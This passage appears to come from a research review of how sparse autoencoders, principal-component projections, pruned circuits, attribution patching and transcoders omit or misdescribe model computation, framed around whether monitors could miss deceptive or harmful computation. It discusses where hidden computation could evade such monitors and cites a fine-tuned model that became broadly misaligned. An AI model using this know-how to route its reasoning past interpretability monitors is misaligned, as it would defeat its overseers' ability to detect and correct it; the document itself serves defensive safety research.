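In 2025, researchers studied what these error nodes do, using similar sentences and the larger Gemma-2-2B. They tested only sentences on which the model strongly preferred the right verb. Overwriting the residual-stream errors at the last word of the prompt, in all but the final two layers, reduced faithfulness to 0.13. With the errors still overwritten, restoring 25 SAE features at layer 18 or 19 to their original values raised faithfulness to around 0.8. Much of the errors' influence on the verb therefore seems to pass through features that the SAEs capture in later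 layers.

One explanation is that the model builds up the representation of a plural subject over several layers, and the SAEs detect it only once it is nearly complete. Another is that the error terms contain other features that the dictionaries missed. A third possibility is that removing the error gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. This last explanation is less convincing on its own, because the errors seem to have carried information about the subject: copying in error terms from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number pushed the model towards the opposite verb form. These results were preliminary and concern one grammatical task.

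Computation that starts in the error term and later becomes readable is less worrying for a defender than computation that stays there, because monitoring several layers might catch it, although monitoring a single layer could miss it. However, Cui, Shen and Yang reported in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) that behaviour suppressed by fixing SAE features could return, mainly through the error term.

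### Feature absorption

An SAE can also miss a feature without making any reconstruction error. Suppose one feature represents words that start with S, and another represents the word "short", so the second never occurs without the first. If both features have length 1 and are perpendicular, an SAE with one entry for each has a penalty of 2λ on the word "short". A single unit-length entry along their sum can reproduce the same activation with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty is therefore lower when the "short" entry represents both features and the "starts with S" entry is inactive on that word.

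Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They first produced it in an artificial setting with four features in perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the entry for the first stopped responding whenever the second was present. The SAE still reconstructed the activations perfectly, so the problem did not show up in the error term.

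The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE had an entry that seemed to detect words starting with S, and it agreed well with a linear probe trained to recognise them (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). But it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate entry for "short" activated instead. Setting that entry to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while no other entry had an effect above 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" direction from the entry, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the entry for "short" was also carrying the information about the first letter.

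Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The average rate rose with the dictionary's size and sparsity, to a high of about 35%. That figure depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand, and the tests covered only first letters, so it is weak evidence of how often other concepts are affected.

If something similar happens with deception, an entry that responds to most lies might not respond to one particular kind, such as false reports of test results, because those have their own entry. Someone watching only the general entry would miss them. Unlike information in the error term, this information is still in the dictionary, so a classifier that reads many entries could recover it, as could a person who knew which other entry to check. SAE entries can also respond differently when the wording of a prompt changes,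 which would make lies even harder to detect.

### Harmful intent: SAE features against raw activations

Identifying a word's first letter is a convenient test because everyone agrees on the answers. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to practical monitoring. They trained probes on raw activations and on SAE features to detect whether a user's prompt to Gemma-2-9B had a harmful purpose, then compared the two.

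The training set had 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. Some harmless prompts contained dangerous-looking text but only asked, for example, how many words it had. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and disguises. Smith and colleagues expected SAE probes to do well on this second set, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

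The probe on raw activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. Probes that read a single SAE feature were much worse, even on the training data. Probes that read about 20 features matched the raw probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap, which fits the idea that they had been trained on too little relevant text.

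A second comparison bears more directly on the error term. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the full reconstruction ĥ, so it could use everything the SAE had kept rather than only a few features. On familiar data, its AUROC was less than 0.003 below that of the probe on h. On new data, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the retrained ones. An AUROC of about 0.95 is still good, so most of the information about harmful intent survived, but the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20. That is a serious loss for a monitor that has to screen many prompts, and it occurred even though no one had tried to hide the information from an SAE.

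Two caveats limit what the comparison shows. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not have a single entry for it. The SAEs also helped the raw probe indirectly. Using SAE features, the team found that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they removed this and other accidental clues before training either kind of probe. Smith and colleagues still considered SAEs useful for exploring data and investigating unexpected behaviour, but gave fundamental research on them a lower priority.

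### Reconstruction quality and behavioural accuracy

A developer could use FVE to decide how far to trust an SAE if better reconstruction reliably gave a better account of behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tests one version of this idea. People often study SAE features one at a time and then assume that their effects add up. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues removed hundreds of different combinations of the 16 most active features and measured the change in the model's behaviour. They fitted an additive model to some of the combinations and used it to predict the effects of the others.

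They then compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B on three tasks. Reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often the predictions got the direction of a change wrong (rank correlations of −0.11 to −0.01) and to how far the additive model's chosen combination fell short of the best one available (0.005 to 0.028). A direct measure of how strongly the features interacted correlated more strongly with both, at 0.27 to 0.43 and 0.20 to 0.24 respectively.

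The experiment kept the error term fixed, so it tests predictions about the readable features and not the effect of leaving the error out. It also does not show that SAE features are arbitrary. In larger models, additive predictions ranked the combinations well on most tasks, and in all 18 comparisons the effects of SAE features were closer to additive than those of random rotations of the same directions. An SAE can therefore give a useful description of behaviour, but its reconstruction score is a poor guide to how useful that description is.

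Explained variance can be a poor guide to how well an SAE preserves a model's predictions. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that reconstruct only the part of an activation that a linear prediction from earlier layers misses. These SAEs explained less of the variance than standard SAEs but preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced activations at several layers at once. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks.

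Other common scores have problems too. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs in which they fixed or restricted parts of the dictionary to random values and trained only the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. A developer could therefore have an SAE that scores well on reconstruction, interpretability and editing and still not know which of the model's features it lacks.

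### Present dictionaries and possible exploitation

These results concern present dictionaries, and none of them shows a model exploiting what the dictionaries omit. Researchers fitted the SAEs after the models had finished training, and nothing in that training rewarded the models for moving computation into the error term. The information about verbs and harmful intent ended up there because of the SAEs' own limitations. The results therefore support premises 1 and 2 but not premise 4, which requires some pressure that pushes computation into the part the SAEs omit.

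Some of the gaps are also getting smaller. Training SAEs on clinical text reduced their error on clinical text, and training them on conversations improved the detection of harmful intent. Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately and trained the SAE on the remainder, which cut the error outside that direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models. However, in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, the smaller error left after specialised training was less linearly predictable than the error of the general-purpose SAEs.

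Refitting the SAE would also make exploitation harder. If a model moved deceptive computation into one SAE's error term, a new SAE would probably learn a dictionary entry for it, provided the computation was strong, frequent in the defender's data and confined to a few directions. To remain in the error term after repeated refitting, the computation would have to be weak, rare in that data or spread over many directions. It isn't clear that a model could do much planning under those restrictions.

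A defender can also use a probe on the raw activations, which has no sparsity penalty. One such probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly where SAE features did not, but it needed thousands of labelled prompts. SAEs were appealing partly because they might reveal behaviour nobody had thought to label, and a defender would have no probe for such behaviour.

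## What low-rank projections and pruned circuits omit

SAEs leave out whatever would take too many active features to describe. Low-rank projections select directions by variance, and pruned circuits select connections by their effect on a chosen score. Each rule systematically excludes some kinds of computation, and chance differences in the data and settings determine whether other kinds are kept.

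A defender can reduce random misses by repeating the search. If each run independently misses a component 30% of the time, five runs will all miss it only about 0.2% of the time. More runs do not help if the selection rule itself excludes the component. This gap also stays in the same place, so optimization pressure would have time to push computation into it.

### Variance and effect

To find principal components, researchers record one layer's activations on many tokens, subtract the average and compute the covariance matrix C. The variance along a unit direction u is uᵀCu. The first component is the direction with the largest variance, the second has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Projecting onto the first k components gives the smallest squared error possible with k directions. But C depends only on that layer's activations, so the components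 don't reflect how later layers use them.

Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated coordinates, x₁ with a variance of 100 and x₂ with a variance of 1, and later layers compute

y = 0.01x₁ + 10x₂

The variances of x₁ and x₂ are 100 and 1, and their downstream gradients are 0.01 and 10. Keeping only x₁ retains 100/101, or 99%, of the variance in the activation. But x₁ contributes 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 to the variance of the output, while x₂ contributes 10² × 1 = 100. The projection therefore keeps about 0.01% of the output variance.

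Rescaling x₂ can also change its share of the variance without changing its effect on y. If x₂ were ten times smaller and the weights applied to it ten times larger, y would be the same, but x₂ would account for 0.01% of the variance instead of 1%.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) expresses a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it. This matches the example only if sensitivity means the squared gradient. With the plain gradient, the products would be 1 and 10, and x₁ would seem to account for 9% of the effect.

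Salfati's measurements on GPT-2 show how far variance and effect can diverge. After layer 3, two of the residual stream's 768 dimensions held 90% of its variance. They are probably an example of the massive activations that Delisle and Tan found to inflate SAE scores. Salfati then projected activations in layers 3 to 8 onto the top components and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

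| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (no projection) | 100% | 47 |

Salfati gives no perplexity for two dimensions, but even keeping eight ruins the model's predictions. Perplexity triples when the projection discards only 0.1% of the variance.

As with SAE reconstructions, some of this damage may come from giving later blocks inputs unlike those they received in training. Errors also add up from block to block. In another experiment, Salfati replaced five blocks in turn with linear approximations, and the approximations' R² (the share of variance explained) fell from 0.94 to 0.60 as more blocks were replaced.

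A comparison on the larger Mistral 7B avoids this problem because it leaves the model intact. Salfati took the 128 directions in block 15 with the most variance and the 128 that best predicted the output of the last block. The two sets overlapped by 4%. By one common measure, two random sets of that size in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%. Salfati also argues that GPT-2 is about equally sensitive to all 768 directions, so importance is spread broadly. But by the paper's own formula, equal sensitivity would make importance as concentrated as variance, so the perplexities are better evidence.

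### Simplified models on new inputs

A projection can look accurate because the test inputs are too easy. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With a projection onto two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard one.

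Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of failure in transformers in an earlier study, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer models on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open. It does this in the second layer, where attention compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier token. The researchers projected the keys and queries onto their top components, computed from 1,000 training strings.

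The simplified model, with only four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which still made almost no mistakes. A version with eight dimensions failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. The top components seemed to capture coarse properties, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but miss finer distinctions that the model needed on unfamiliar strings.

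Simplification can also make a model look more capable than it is. When Friedman and colleagues put all the attention on the highest-scoring token, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings.

A repeat of the projection test used four-layer models trained to complete Java code. The projection changed predictions more on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. These were all small models, and each test simplified only one part of the model.

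Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the components came from training data, which may not have contained the features the model needed elsewhere. More varied data would help with that. The second is that a feature can be present in the data but have little variance, perhaps because it is rare or hard to compute, so PCA will rank it low.

A feature that adds a vector of length a on a fraction p of tokens contributes p(1 − p)a² to the variance. A feature of length 10 that occurs on one token in 10,000 contributes 0.01, while a feature of length 1 that occurs on half of all tokens contributes 0.25. PCA therefore systematically drops rare and weak features, however much they affect the output. It handles dense structure better than an SAE does because it has no sparsity penalty, but it shares the SAE's bias against rare features.

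How much of a feature PCA preserves depends partly on chance. PCA keeps a subspace, so a feature leaves a trace if its direction partly overlaps with that subspace. A random direction in 768 dimensions keeps about 10% of its length when projected onto an eight-dimensional subspace (√(8/768) ≈ 0.10). A particular feature may keep much more or much less, for reasons unrelated to its importance.

### How researchers find a circuit

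Circuit discovery measures effects on the output, so it doesn't rank by variance. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers write many such prompts and pair each with a corrupted prompt, for example one with different names.

They then treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each node to every node in later layers that can receive its output. For Pythia-410M, a mid-sized research model, this gives 80,581 edges.

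To ablate one edge, researchers run the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one. In the clean run, they replace the sender's contribution to the receiver's input with its contribution from the corrupted run. Other receivers still get the sender's clean contribution. The edge's score is the resulting change in the output, often measured by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's. If the model is certain of one token and the circuit gives that token probability q, the divergence is −ln q.

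At each step, the automated method ACDC deletes an edge e from the current circuit C if

KL(model ‖ C without e) − KL(model ‖ C) < τ

where τ is the threshold. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

The small losses from deleting individual edges add up. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on Pythia-1.4B for a copying task, with a threshold of about 0.0006. ACDC kept 2.6% of the edges, and the resulting circuit had a divergence of 0.50 from the model. If the model were certain of the right token, the circuit would give that token a probability of about 61%. The average deletion added about 0.000006 to the divergence, but there were some 78,500 deletions. Pruning therefore systematically removes computation that is spread thinly over many connections. The threshold also has no natural value. Moving it one step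 up or down the grid that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two to three.

### Attribution patching

Each ablation needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing them one by one is impractical, so researchers often use an estimate called attribution patching. If a component's activation is a on the clean prompt and a + δ on the corrupted one, and M is the score, then

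M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

Two forward passes give δ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Many saliency maps use the same estimate, applied to a model's inputs.

The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays about the same between a and a + δ. Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways the estimate misses important components.

Gradient-based estimates can fail because of saturation, when the clean activation lies on a flat part of a nonlinear function. For example, suppose the corrupted prompt moves the input z of a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), from 10 to −10. The slope at z = 10 is about 0.000045, so the estimated change is 0.000045 × 20, or about 0.0009. The sigmoid actually falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005, a change of about 1, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100. Attention heads are prone to this error because the weight on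 a token follows a sigmoid as that token's key changes. Kramár and colleagues correct it by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

The other is cancellation, which can happen when a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later components have opposite signs. In one neuron whose effect the standard method badly underestimated, the direct effect was 12.2 times the total. If, for example, the direct effect is 12.2 and the indirect effect is −11.2, the total is 1, but overstating the indirect effect by 9% brings the estimated total to about zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the calculation with the gradient through a different layer removed each time, then averaging the absolute values of the results.

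Saturation is a more systematic error than cancellation. Attribution patching will tend to miss any component that acts as a switch and is firmly in one position on the clean prompt. A behaviour that a model shows only in certain circumstances could depend on such a switch. Cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces it.

The usual safeguard is to run real ablations on the components with the highest estimates. This catches estimates that are too high, but it misses components with wrongly low estimates because they are never tested. Kramár and colleagues also propose ablating random groups of the remaining components to set a statistical upper limit on the largest missed effect. The limit depends on effects roughly adding up and applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

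*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures attribution patching's errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinearity in the rest of the network rather than in the component itself, which explains why corrections based only on the component's own activation function work badly.

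Their solution is to add a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. This requires one more backward pass. In the sigmoid example, it raises the estimate only from 0.0009 to 0.01. Splitting the move into five steps and correcting each one, as Zhang and Wang recommend for large changes, would give 0.86. On the IOI task in Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the average error from 20% to 3.5%. On factual recall in the same model, it reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

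A second-order term that is large relative to the original estimate is also a warning sign. In the sigmoid example the ratio is about 10, far above the cut-off of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang used on Pythia-410M. On that model, the cut-off caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but most of the estimates it flagged had smaller errors.

Safety researchers already use the simple estimate. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied an OpenAI model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They selected the 100 SAE entries whose attribution on misaligned answers most exceeded that on aligned ones, then tested them by adding them to a model's activations or suppressing them. Many changed how often the model gave misaligned answers, and the strongest was an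 entry associated with provocative, extreme language. This is good evidence that those entries matter, but little evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested only 100 entries, while OpenAI's team typically uses SAEs with two million, and they warn that the estimate is poor on the plateau of a sigmoid.

### Backup components and joint effects

Even exact ablation can be misleading if one component can compensate for the loss of another. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe earlier work on the "Hydra effect", in which other attention heads increase their contribution after researchers ablate an important one. Researchers have seen similar compensation in the IOI task.

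Suppose head A adds 1 to the score. Head B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 0.8 if A is missing. Ablating A lowers the score by only 0.2, and ablating B has no effect. Ablating both lowers it by 1. With a threshold of 0.3, a method that scores each head separately on the intact model will delete both and lose the whole behaviour.

ACDC does better because it measures effects again after each deletion. It works backwards from the output, and B must come after A to respond to A's absence, so ACDC will usually test B first and delete it. Removing A then has the full effect of 1, so A stays and the finished circuit reproduces the behaviour. But a developer who disabled A in the real model, expecting the behaviour to stop, would find most of it intact. If two heads instead do the same job in parallel, which one survives depends on the order of testing and is closer to chance.

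Components that work only in combination cause the opposite problem. If a behaviour needs both A and B, removing either one stops it, so a test that removes components will find both. Some researchers instead start from the corrupted run and restore components one at a time. This test misses both A and B, because restoring either one alone does nothing. It does detect backup heads, since either head is enough alone, so using both kinds of test would reveal more than using one.

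In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) tried to recover joint effects in circuits built from transcoder features. They raised the scores of features just below the cut-off that contributed more alongside the selected features than their separate effects would predict. On indirect object identification (IOI) in Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced the divergence of 50-feature circuits from 1.33 to 1.22. It made no difference to 200-feature circuits, which still recovered only 43% of the model's preference for the right name. Pairs of features near the cut-off therefore explain little of what was missing.

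### Inputs on which published circuits fail

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it matches the model on average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits matched worst. Besides IOI, they tested a "greater-than" circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, and a "docstring" circuit, which predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence for all million pairs.

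| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of the right name, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the IOI circuit gave that name a probability of 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 would mean about one in two million. The averages are high partly because this test was harder than the original, in which the IOI pairs differed only in the names. These pairs could also differ in the place and the object.

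Some of the failures followed a pattern. The worst IOI prompts often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit may be inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when a romantic object appears. They did not identify such components, and the dataset contained only eight objects, so this remains a hypothesis. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases shared the same corrupted prompt, from which the circuit tended to predict the parameter "file". The greater-than circuit matched the model better, with the same top prediction even in the ten worst cases.

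Averaging makes failures like these likely. Suppose a connection changes the divergence by 1, but only on one prompt in 2,000. Its average effect is 0.0005, which is below the threshold of about 0.0006 that Bayat Makou and colleagues used for Pythia-1.4B. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that responded only to a particular name in the IOI task, and noted that averaging over prompts gives them little weight. Pruning therefore systematically drops computation that matters on few of the chosen prompts, and it cannot detect computation that is inactive on all of them.

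More testing helps, but detecting rare failures takes many samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 31,000 independent samples are needed to put an upper limit on the 99.9th percentile of the divergence with 99.9% confidence. That limit does not cover the worst one in 1,000 inputs. Covering those would require a stronger guarantee, such as a proof about the circuit.

### Circuits that change with the data

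Repeating circuit discovery on different data often produces a different circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether these differences are meaningful. Their models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. For example, after A B C D … A B C, the next token should be D. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control group, and ran discovery three times for each group on each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

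Circuits from different bands contained different edges but worked about equally well on every band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits also differed between repetitions within one band. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

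Chance thus seems to partly determine which of several interchangeable edges ends up in a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This suits someone who wants a stable description of the task, but a defender looking for hidden computation would do better to examine every edge that appears in any run.

The way researchers test a circuit can hide how much the circuit leaves out. Many studies keep all of each selected component's outgoing connections, even those the algorithm deleted. In the copying task, this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

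Rephrasing a prompt may have deeper effects than changing its tokens. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small across sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no edges with circuits from the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Low overlap alone is weak evidence for this, since the copying circuits also looked very different yet were interchangeable. But they also report that when they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs on another, it moved towards singular verbs instead. If deceptive behaviour varied with phrasing in this way, a circuit found with one set of prompts could miss much of it.

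Some apparent failures come from the scoring formula. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness on a prompt as |1 − Q_circuit/Q_model|, where Q is how much the preference for the right answer changes between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. If Q is 0.01 for the model and 0.21 for the circuit, the score is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. They found that most of the extreme scores came from prompts on which the model had almost no preference. Small denominators do not explain the failures in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, which uses KL divergence and so does not divide by Q_model.

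### When the score favours the worse circuit

Discovery methods use a faithfulness score to decide what to keep, so errors in the score affect what they omit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score can at least pick the better of two equal-sized circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They ran four discovery methods on IOI and three other tasks in pretrained language models. For each pair, they compared the circuits' faithfulness scores with how often each circuit gave the right answer on new prompts. For three of the four tasks, the right answer meant the model's own answer.

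Choosing by score picked the circuit that did worse on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. Choosing at random would be wrong about half the time, so the score is informative. The mistakes were also fairly small, lowering accuracy by an average of one or two percentage points. But these figures come from runs that replaced the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts. When Geng and colleagues replaced them with zeros, the score was wrong in 38% to 44% of pairs, and for one method the average drop in accuracy rose to nearly 12 points.

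Geng and colleagues propose that replacing the outside signals changes the conditions in which the remaining components operate. A circuit can then score well because it tolerates the replacements, even if it is a poorer account of the model. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score consistently ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

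The experiment involved trying up to 50 restorations for each pair, so it shows that the replaced signals can decide the ranking, but not how often they are the main cause. The accuracy measure also replaces signals from outside the circuit with ones from other prompts, so it may overrate a circuit that happens to tolerate those replacements.

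## Explanations that reconstruct well but describe the wrong mechanism

SAEs, projections and pruned circuits all leave something out, but a very small error term doesn't guarantee that a tool is safe. Different computations can produce the same numbers, so a tool can rebuild a model's activations almost perfectly and still be wrong about how the model computed them or what it uses them for.

### How circuit tracing fills its gaps

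Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacement models for a small 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their cross-layer transcoders compute

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of entries that read from it, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million entries, with about 88 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the error was still 21.7% with 30 million entries.

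Barez and colleagues cite 50% agreement for the 18-layer model, but Ameisen and colleagues measured this only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence. These tokens are a hard test, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

To study one prompt, researchers build a local replacement model with the fixed attention patterns and added corrections described earlier. They also fix the denominators that the original model uses to rescale activations. Each correction is a constant, y − ŷ, for one layer and token, so the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is.

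With the attention patterns fixed, active entries affect one another linearly, so researchers can draw the computation as a graph in which each entry's input is the sum of its incoming edges. The corrections appear as error nodes, which influence later nodes but have no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace the computation back past them.

Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and its transcoder predicts 8. The error node adds the missing 2, so the local replacement model matches the MLP exactly. If a change to the input lowers the MLP's output to 4 but the transcoder's only to 7, the error node still adds 2, and the local replacement model gives 9 instead of 4. Nobody could have predicted this mismatch from the exact match on the original prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

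Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the influence entering nodes that comes from transcoder features and prompt tokens, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. On one example prompt, about interviews with patent examiners, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a set of single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is lower because losses compound along a path. If error nodes supply 20% of the influence at every step, for example, 64% remains after two steps and 41% after four. Single-layer transcoders tend to produce longer paths, which lowers their replacement score further.

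Both scores would be perfect for any transcoder with no reconstruction error, even one that computed its outputs differently from the original model. To test the mechanism more directly, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to an activation in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Agreement got much worse in later layers. Larger transcoders had smaller reconstruction errors but did slightly worse on this test.

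The graphs are still informative. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one entry on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first entry from the original model. But fixing the attention patterns can hide the important step. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to an entry that marks the correct option. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, and no error node indicated that this step was missing.

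*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on reconstruction error. It compares transcoders with simplified MLPs that keep only some of the model's own neurons. The transcoders' reconstruction error was between those of two simplified MLPs, but substituting the transcoders into the model changed its predictions substantially more than substituting any of the simplified MLPs did.

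### A transcoder that learns a different computation

Real models rarely come with a known mechanism to compare against. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, therefore used a small network whose computation is known exactly. It takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so one term handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. A transcoder trained on random, mostly zero inputs learned almost exactly this solution.

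Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the transcoder's training data. The transcoder learned an extra entry of the form

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which activates on p and outputs p. The original network does nothing special with p, so the transcoder had memorised an example that the original had not. The sparsity penalty encourages this because the honest solution needs three active entries on p and the memorised one needs only one. Memorisation required both repeated data and pressure for sparsity, and depended on the product of the two.

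The memorised solution can fail when the input changes slightly. Let λ = 1 and b = 2, and suppose only the memorised entry is active near p. On p itself, the entry has the value 3 − 2 = 1 and the reconstruction error is zero. If the first input falls to 0.9, the original returns (0.9, 1, 1) in its first three positions, but the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An explanation based on this entry would attribute each of these outputs to all three inputs, although in the original each depends on only one.

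Olah gives a reason why such divergence is limited. A transcoder replaces the model one step at a time and has to match the original's residual stream after each step, using a single nonlinear operation. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same list in different ways, but if their memory contents also had to match after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. The toy transcoder's mistake fits within this limit because it happens inside a single step.

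Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, since an entry at an early layer can write directly to a later layer's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a hand-built network to demonstrate the problem. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer compares the members of each pair, and the second combines the results. The transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs on all 16 possible inputs without ever activating an entry in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the answer. Deleting the second-layer neuron from the original network stops it from computing the answer, so the transcoder had skipped a step that the network uses.

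The sparsity penalty favours such shortcuts. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of an entry's output vectors, so writing to 16 layers with equal strength makes that length only √16 = 4 times as large as writing to one. Activating a separate entry in each layer would incur a larger penalty. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active entries in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

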